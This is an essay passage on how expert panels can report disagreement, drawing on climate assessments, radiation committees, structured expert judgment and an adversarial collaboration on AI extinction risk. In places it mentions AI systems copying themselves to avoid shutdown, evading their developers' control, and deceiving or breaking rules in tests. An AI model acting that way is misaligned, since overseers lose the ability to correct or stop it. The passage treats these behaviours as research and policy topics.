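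Many of them replied that it wasn't. One critique ran to more than 450 pages, according to TagTeam's *Feds try to dodge lawsuit against their bogus climate report*, an article openly critical of the report. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine produced a 135-page assessment, which concluded that the evidence linking emissions to public harm had become stronger since 2009, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback*. Several scientists cited in the report said that it misrepresented their work. One of them, the epidemiologist Kristie Ebi, told Inside Climate News, for *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*, that the report had cited her research on carbon dioxide and health misleadingly.

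One advantage of letting dissenters write a full report is that their critics have something specific to answer. In the same article, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler called the five authors "the gold standard of climate skepticism" and argued that if they could do no better than this report, skeptics had no legitimate case. That goes too far, since five people working quickly may not have produced the best case available.

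Two campaign groups, the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists, sued in August 2025 under a 1972 law that requires federal advisory committees to meet in public, keep open records and have a fairly balanced membership. The Energy Department disbanded the five-member group, argued that the case was moot, and claimed that the members had merely exchanged information with an official. The judge disagreed in September 2025, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, and found that the members had given advice on climate policy and had not simply reviewed the literature.

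The judge entered judgment on 30 January 2026. By then the department had released records showing that the group had met in secret at least 18 times, TribLive reports. The ruling concerned how the department had run the group. It did not settle any scientific question or require the department to withdraw the report.

Two weeks later the EPA announced it was repealing the endangerment finding anyway. *EPA’s final ruling on CO2* (2026), a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, quotes the agency as saying it was not relying on the group's report "for any aspect of this final action". The agency argued mainly that the Clean Air Act gives it no authority over pollutants without direct local or regional effects, and that regulating vehicle emissions would be costly and futile.

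The report therefore passed through all three steps, but the government that cited it as grounds for a major decision dropped it within seven months. The decision survived, which suggests that the report had not been necessary. The administration wanted the repeal for other reasons, and when its scientific argument came under attack, it used a legal one.

Relying on the report may have made the repeal easier to challenge. States, cities and campaign groups have asked a federal appeals court to overturn the repeal. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, they complain that the final rule used technical analyses the EPA carried out after public comment closed. In July 2026 many of them asked the court to pause the case for 30 days. In their motion, quoted by Menton (2026) in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, they argue that the EPA first based its claim of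 futility on the group's draft and then substituted a new analysis with undisclosed methods. Menton supports the repeal and considers this objection trivial. The case was still pending in August.

### Dissent in a report and a report by dissenters

BEIR III published Rossi's low estimate in the same volume as the committee's preferred estimate and Radford's high one. The CERRIE minority report gave only one side of the argument, under a title that included the committee's name. The Energy Department's report went further, because the choice of authors made a minority view look like a consensus. All five doubted the mainstream view, so they could agree on a text that looked like a unanimous expert finding.

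Wright also used "balance" in a different sense from the 1972 law. He wanted a skeptical report to offset the many mainstream ones, which is defensible if people read both kinds. The law requires balance within each committee, so that a member who disagrees can object before the report is published. The law's approach is safer when a government relies on a single document, as the EPA did in its proposal.

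The climate case is a poor argument for excluding dissent from ordinary assessments. The American government commissioned its own skeptical report rather than basing policy on dissent recorded in an IPCC report. CERRIE gives some reason to think that exclusion can backfire. The committee left out a short dissenting statement that it could have answered in the same report, and a separate report appeared instead. But this is only one case, and Bramhall and Busby might have published their own report anyway.

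Neither of the two international AI assessments is a report by dissenters. The International AI Safety Report's contributors include critics of extinction forecasts, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, so Yoshua Bengio's leadership doesn't make it one. A government that wanted an official report dismissing the risk of extinction, or one declaring it imminent, could find five qualified people to write either, because the surveys of AI researchers show that enough of them hold each view.

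### Has the split over AI become official?

The interim Safety Report of May 2024 recorded disagreement about loss of control, and some of the press made disagreement the main story. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* said that experts disagreed about some of the biggest risks, including mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control. The article did not give the number of experts on each side or their reasons. It cited the report as evidence of a split, which is the second of the three steps. The Singapore Consensus did the same when it quoted the 2025 edition.

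But nobody quoted in the article treated the split as a reason to wait. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said the report would play "a substantial role" in the next international summit. Marietje Schaake of Stanford University said that much remained unclear but that political leaders should act anyway, to limit present harms and prepare for more powerful systems. According to the article, there was broad agreement that governments should give priority to understanding the technology better. This is one story in a specialist publication, so it can't show how the press in general covered the report.

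To prove that an assessment had delayed regulation, a critic would need to find a government or company that cited the recorded split as its reason for waiting, and show that it would otherwise have acted. The second step is difficult because opponents of regulation have plenty of other arguments. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, for example, dismissed the warnings of extinction as unscientific. Someone who says there is no danger doesn't need an official finding that experts are divided, and such a finding might even weaken their case.

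Official recognition of a split among experts can also support action. If experts disagree about whether a disaster is likely, one official will conclude that it is too early to regulate and another that it would be reckless not to prepare. The 2026 Safety Report takes the second position when it tells policymakers to prepare for a risk of uncertain likelihood. So even if a government did quote the disagreement, it would probably draw whichever conclusion fit its existing view of caution.

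Some lawmakers have acted on the risk of losing control of AI while experts still disagreed about it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers of the most advanced models should assess. The California law SB 53, signed that September, covers incidents in which a model evades the control of its developer or user. It applies when there is a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage.

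These texts give official standing to loss of control as a subject for regulation, but much less to the claim that AI could cause extinction. A legislator who thinks that claim is absurd could still vote for a law about an incident that injures 51 people.

The assessments also seem unlikely to have caused either text. The EU's AI Act, which the code helps companies to follow, already mentioned "unintended issues of control" in its preamble, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024, two months before the interim Safety Report appeared. In California, the legislator behind SB 53 had introduced an earlier bill in February 2024 that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Concern about control had therefore reached lawmakers by other routes. The Safety Report may have influenced the later drafts, but Bengio helped chair the drafting of the EU code, which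 makes it even harder to separate the report's influence from his own.

### When panel members comment in public

People can also invoke an official panel's authority by citing what its members say at events. On 21 September 2026, members of the UN's scientific panel on AI spoke in New York alongside the General Assembly. AFP asked about recent warnings, particularly the one Jacob Coxon gave when he resigned from Anthropic. The Straits Times ran the resulting story under the headline *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*.

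The three members it quotes made different points. Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, said that scientists should invest in finding out what they do and don't know, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, one of the panel's chairs, objected to a debate in which AI either kills everyone or "doesn't really matter", so she was criticising the dismissive side as well. Bengio, the other chair, wanted people to separate what scientists know from plausible extrapolations, on which experts still disagree. He warned that if one side shouts, the other can shout too, and called for a rational discussion that included how severe the risks are.

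None of this is a judgment that extinction is unlikely. Calling a warning too loud doesn't mean it is wrong, and Bengio has argued for years that the danger is grave. Barral's remark comes closest to the low-risk view, though readers might want to consider her employer's interests. The members were also answering a reporter's question, not presenting an agreed position. Their panel's preliminary report doesn't mention extinction, so they had no finding on it to repeat.

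The headline does not make these distinctions, and someone could easily quote it as evidence that the UN's scientists reject the high-risk view. The summary above the story, which is labelled as AI-generated, goes further and describes the experts as highlighting "differing opinions over alarmist claims of existential threats". None of the three used the word "alarmist" in the remarks that AFP quotes.

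## How can a report describe a split accurately?

Writers who want to say more than "experts disagree" can borrow methods from climate science, nuclear safety, the courts and forecasting research. People in those fields didn't design their methods for an event like human extinction, so each one needs some adapting.

### Rating evidence and agreement separately

The best-known system is the IPCC's, which Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) describe in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*. For each main finding, authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings into a level of confidence, from very low to very high, and explain in the chapter how they arrived at it. If they can also estimate a probability, they choose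 a term from a fixed scale, on which "very likely" means at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "very unlikely" at most 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" at most 1%.

The separate ratings are useful because experts can agree about something they have barely studied, or disagree about how to interpret a large body of good data. The IPCC's 2013 report applied this language to the problem the 2007 summary had handled badly. The report said that a collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could raise sea level substantially above the projected range this century, and expressed medium confidence that the extra rise would not exceed several tenths of a metre. Planners could see both the size of the danger and how far to trust the estimate.

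For AI extinction, a panel would probably rate the evidence as limited and the agreement as low, which gives low confidence. "Low confidence that AI will cause extinction" sounds reassuring, but the same ratings would also give low confidence that it won't. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors not to treat confidence as a probability, but many readers have never seen that warning, so a panel would have to print both statements.

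Readers also misjudge the probability words. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, reports that laypeople from 24 countries, who read IPCC sentences in 17 languages, tended to place the probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) reports that people asked to put a number on "very likely" gave an average of 62%. Adding the numbers in brackets after the words helped only somewhat. According to Verma, Howgego and Padma on the news site SciDev.Net, 27% of participants understood the terms correctly without the numbers and 40% with them.

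If officials misread the words in the same way, they would take "very unlikely" to mean a probability closer to 50% than the panel intended, and so overestimate a small risk. The scale is also too coarse for extinction risk. In the invented panel of 100 experts introduced earlier, 90 gave an estimate of 10% or less, so "very unlikely" would cover both an estimate of 0.1% and one of 10%. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC let authors add a narrower range beside the word, such as "likely (65%–75%)", when the evidence allows it.

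Even a numerical range can conceal a split. *Communicating about Uncertainty in Climate Change, Part II*, from Shaping Tomorrow's World, points out that a probability "between .1 and .9" might mean that every expert is unsure within that range, or that some say 0.1 and the rest say 0.9. Authors can't fix this with better wording, because the range doesn't preserve the individual experts' estimates.

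Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend that authors consider writing down their own assessments before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. A panel assessing AI extinction risk that did this would have a record of how its members differed before they began to negotiate.

### Showing each expert's judgment

In 1995, Granger Morgan and David Keith published interviews with 16 leading American climate scientists. They asked each one for probability distributions, including one for how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide in the air doubled. They plotted the 16 answers side by side without averaging them. Readers could see that most of the ranges overlapped and that one scientist expected hardly any warming. Morgan and Keith concluded that the experts disagreed more than consensus documents often conveyed.

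Zickfeld, Morgan and colleagues (2010), in *Expert judgments about transient climate response to alternative future trajectories*, interviewed 14 climate scientists face to face about three scenarios. All 14 named the effect of clouds as their largest source of uncertainty about future temperatures. Ten gave more than a 17% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually cause more than 4.5°C of warming, the top of the IPCC's "likely" range. A single pooled estimate could have hidden both results, and governments could use the first to decide which research to fund.

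Keith argued in *When Is It Appropriate to Combine Expert Judgments?* (1996) that averaging makes sense when experts share a model of how something works and differ only in their measurements or guesses. When they hold different models, the average may describe a world that none of them expects. Suppose one expert expects the sea to rise by 20 centimetres because ice sheets respond slowly, and another expects two metres because the ice sheets will collapse. A wall built for the average of 1.1 metres would be far too high if the first expert is right and far too low if the second is. Keith also warned against treating the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is correct. He preferred to work out what each model implies for policy.

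Keith's advice seems to apply to AI extinction risk. Field's survey found one cluster of researchers who see advanced AI as a controllable tool and another who see it as an uncontrollable agent. If someone in the first group puts the risk at 0.1% and someone in the second puts it at 50%, the average is about 25%, which neither would accept as an estimate of the risk.

The weakness of reporting answers separately is that a government still has to choose one policy. If the panel refuses to weigh the models, the minister has to do it with less knowledge, or can pick a favourite expert from the chart. The chart also depends on who was interviewed. Morgan and Keith chose sixteen leading scientists rather than a representative sample of the field, and a different choice of AI experts could move most of the answers up or down.

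### Weighting experts by their past accuracy

The mathematician Roger Cooke takes the opposite approach, combining the judgments but giving more weight to experts who have earned it. His method has four steps:

1. Each expert answers the real questions and a set of calibration questions, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. For every quantity, the expert gives a low value, a middle value and a high value, with a 5% chance that the truth lies below the low one and a 5% chance that it lies above the high one.
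2. The analyst checks whether the true answers fall where the expert's own probabilities say they should. With 20 calibration questions, about two answers should fall outside the expert's ranges. If ten do, the expert is badly overconfident, because a well-calibrated person would do that poorly less than once in 100,000 tries.
3. The analyst also scores how narrow the ranges are, since anyone can avoid mistakes by giving uselessly wide ones.
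4. Experts who score well on both counts get more weight in the final answer, and the worst may get none.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) list uses of the method in nuclear safety for the European Union and the American nuclear regulator, in research on air pollution in Kuwait, and in estimates of food-borne disease for the World Health Organization. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested it on 33 studies by holding back some calibration questions. In 26 of the studies, weighting experts by performance scored better than weighting them equally on a combined measure of accuracy and narrowness.

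Analysts can't test forecasters' skill at predicting human extinction, because there are no past cases to ask about. They would have to use questions on another subject and assume that skill carries over. AI progress is the obvious substitute, but Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues give two reasons for doubt in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. First, most evidence on forecasting skill concerns geopolitical questions that resolve within two years. In one large comparison, the average question was open for 214 days. Second, in the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier tournament, specialists and superforecasters often agreed about AI in the short term while disagreeing about extinction.

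Where the two groups differed, the test would have favoured the specialists. They expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2035, but AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in 2025. Under Cooke's method, a series of such results would give the specialists more weight, which would raise the combined estimate of extinction risk. But a panel that used these weights should state that they reflect skill at forecasting AI progress.

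### Printing the dissent and answering it

A panel can also let members who disagree write their own account. After the panel circulates a near-final draft, anyone who still objects writes a signed statement identifying the disputed finding and giving reasons. The majority writes a reply, and each side sees the other's text before publication so it can correct mistakes. Appeal judges in many countries do something like this when they circulate draft opinions, and a majority opinion often answers the dissent directly.

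Scientific committees sometimes print dissents too. In 2002, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that making cars smaller and lighter had probably caused between 1,300 and 2,600 additional road deaths in 1993. Two members, David Greene and Maryann Keller, argued that the evidence did not support this, and the council published their dissent as an appendix. The dissent was signed and concerned only safety, so readers could see who disputed which finding and why.

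The majority's reply to a dissent is the part of a report that committees most easily leave out. When the National Academy of Sciences printed its two radiation dissents in 1980, it disclaimed responsibility for them but did not answer them in the same place, so readers had to judge each argument without help. A reply would also have to meet the same standard as the dissent, because readers can't learn whether the minority's argument has a flaw if the majority only repeats that most members disagree.

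Signed statements can distort a split as well as clarify it. Koehler found that a short quotation from a dissenter affected people even when they could see the exact vote. A dissent of several pages might affect them more. The panel should at least print, beside each statement, the number of members who support it. People are also most likely to write a dissent when they feel strongly. In the invented panel, someone at 0.1% and someone at 50% might each write one while the 70 experts between 1% and 10% have no statement, which would make a moderate group look like two opposing camps.

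### Asking opponents what would change their minds

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why, usually with a neutral moderator. Each side has to describe the other's view fairly, and both try to agree in advance on evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran such a project on AI risk in April and May 2023 and published the results in 2024.

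Its researchers recruited 11 "skeptics" and 11 "concerned" participants. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the earlier tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, had recommended many of them. Over eight weeks, the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

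Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side to summarise each other's views and look for "cruxes". A crux is a question whose answer, usually known by 2030, would change someone's estimate of the long-term risk. Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas. The staff turned the most promising into 33 questions for forecasts of about ten minutes each, and chose four for forecasts that took around an hour.

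A good crux is a question whose two possible answers would lead to very different estimates of the risk. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a skeptic who starts with a 1% estimate and thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer to some question will be yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. The average of the two results, weighted by their chances, has to be 1% again, because anyone who expected the answer to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already.

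The two groups gave these estimates of the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The term covered both extinction and a permanent collapse, such as a fall to fewer than a million people for at least a million years. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six attributed the change to how politicians and the public had responded to AI, not to the discussions. GPT-4 had come out only weeks before the project began. Five skeptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

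The most useful shared crux was whether the evaluation group METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The skeptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. The Hugging Face attack, which METR later investigated, was a demonstration of that general kind, although it fell short of what the question described. Interviewing the same 22 people again would show whether the attack changed their views.

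The groups agreed on more than their estimates suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. When asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population, the skeptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic expected this in 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

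An assessment could describe those four disagreements in a short paragraph that a research ministry could act on. The ministry would also benefit from knowing that several skeptics considered their own estimates alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy as a 25% chance. The panel would put that person in the low-risk group if it sorted people by probability, but in the high-risk group if it sorted them by what they wanted governments to do.

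The small changes of opinion are consistent with other results. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion in the earlier tournament barely changed either side's views, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. In other fields, *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of scholars who had tried the method reported a change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% said it was complicated.

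One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* thought the failure to persuade the superforecasters was strong evidence against the concerned side, since long arguments about the future are usually wrong and the superforecasters had good track records. Another had suggested that the concerned side needs longer arguments simply because it predicts a break with history. Both may be right, because people can only predict an unprecedented event by reasoning beyond past cases, and such reasoning often fails.

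The method's main weakness for an assessment is its sample. The organisers chose 22 people because they disagreed strongly, 11 from each side, so the study can explain why the two sides disagree but can't show how many people hold each view. A report that described the two groups without saying how they were recruited would create a false balance.

### One panel described four ways

The invented panel makes it easier to compare what different descriptions tell a minister. Its 100 members gave estimates from 0.1% to 50%. The shortest description is the one the AI assessments tend to use:

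> Experts disagree about whether AI could cause human extinction.

The minister learns that the question isn't settled. No panel member ruled out extinction, and only ten put its probability as high as 50%, but the minister could easily infer that half the panel expects extinction and half rules it out.

> The panel's median estimate of the probability of extinction is 5%.

This gives the minister a sense of scale and shows that the typical member takes the possibility seriously. But it sounds like a joint finding, although 70 of the 100 members gave a different figure. The sentence would be the same if every member had answered 5%. The minister also wouldn't learn that one member in ten puts the chance of disaster at 50%, or that one in five puts it at 0.1%.

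> Of the panel's 100 members, 20 put the probability at 0.1%, 25 at 1%, 30 at 5%, 15 at 10%, and 10 at 50%.

The full distribution takes only one sentence, so an executive summary has room for it. It lets the minister choose a threshold and count the members above it, but it doesn't show why they differ. The minister may count the answers as votes, although members who trained together may share the same mistakes. The minister may also make the error Keith warned about and conclude from the ten members at 50% that there is a 10% chance they are right.

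The fourth description adds the evidence behind each group. The reasons below are as invented as the numbers, but they resemble arguments that real experts make:

| Estimate | Members | Main reasons | What the reasons rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20 | Nobody has found a practical way for AI to kill everyone, and AI depends on people for power and chips | Physical and economic arguments about today's machines |
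| 1% | 25 | Society will notice warning signs and respond | Past experience with technologies whose failures people survived |
| 5% | 30 | Systems already deceive and break rules, but the route to extinction is unclear | Laboratory tests and a few real incidents, plus a guess about the later steps |
| 10% | 15 | Companies are racing and governments will respond too slowly | The same tests and incidents, plus a judgment about politics |
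| 50% | 10 | AI will soon improve itself beyond human control and have little reason to spare people | A chain of theoretical arguments, with tests of only the early steps |

A minister who reads this table can see that the middle groups accept much the same experiments and differ mainly about how people will react. That is useful because a government has some control over how it reacts. The table also shows that no group has direct evidence about extinction. Someone who read only the distribution might assume that the ten most worried members knew of an experiment the others had missed, or that the 20 least worried had proved extinction couldn't happen.

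This version can still mislead, because a single row of reasons makes each group look more unified than it is, and people don't always know why they believe something. The panel's staff would have to collect the reasons from the members, ideally before any discussion, and let each group correct its own row. The third column also requires judgment, and members may disagree about its wording, though that would be a better argument for a panel to have than one over the word "some". A member at 50% might object that "theoretical" is dismissive, and a member at 0.1% might object that "today's machines" makes the argument sound short-sighted.

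### Do numbers make guesses look like science?

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to extinction probabilities applies to three of these four descriptions. A minister may treat a 5% chance of extinction like a 5% chance of flooding estimated from a century of river records.

The usual reply is that people who avoid numbers are still guessing. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, argues that policy debates already rest on implicit forecasts.

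Vague words also let people think they agree when they don't. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked, the colleagues who had approved the phrase gave odds ranging from 20–80 to 80–20. The 2026 Safety Report's "sufficiently likely" could cover a similar range of odds.

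Karger's reply shows that words are no more reliable than numbers, but that doesn't make the numbers more reliable. There is also evidence that some experts' uncertainty doesn't fit into a single probability. *Do probabilistic expert elicitations capture scientists' uncertainty about climate change?* describes a choice experiment on how sensitive the climate is to carbon dioxide, a thoroughly studied quantity. Some of the climate scientists made choices that no consistent set of probabilities could explain, because their knowledge was too ambiguous. AI experts know far less about extinction risk than these scientists know about climate sensitivity.

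In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) proposes separating likelihood from ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might put the probability of rolling a star at one in three, based on the sides you have seen. But you have firm evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, and up to four could have one. Lohn calls the first figure (1/6) "belief" and the second (4/6) "plausibility", and the gap between them is ignorance.

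An expert who says that extinction is 25% likely may have nearly complete evidence that points to a one-in-four chance, or almost no evidence, with one part for extinction and three parts against. In the first case, belief and plausibility are both 25%. In the second, by Lohn's arithmetic, belief is 0.1% and plausibility is 99.7%. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for the probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

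Those two questions are worth asking, but answering them with numbers brings back the original problem. Lohn concedes that belief and plausibility are also attempts "to quantify the unknowable", and the results depend heavily on how analysts treat ignorance. In his example, two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If they have no view about the remaining 85% and 80%, their combined belief is 32%. If they are certain that the remainder counts against a catastrophe, their combined belief is about 4% or less, depending on the formula. Another drawback is that plausibility is close to 100% for any disaster that nobody has found evidence against, including an invented one.

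A panel can avoid much of the false precision by giving exact figures only for what it has counted. For example, it can report that 45 of its 100 members put the probability at 1% or less, which anyone can check against the members' answers. The panel has no comparable way to check a claim about the future, such as "the probability is 5%".
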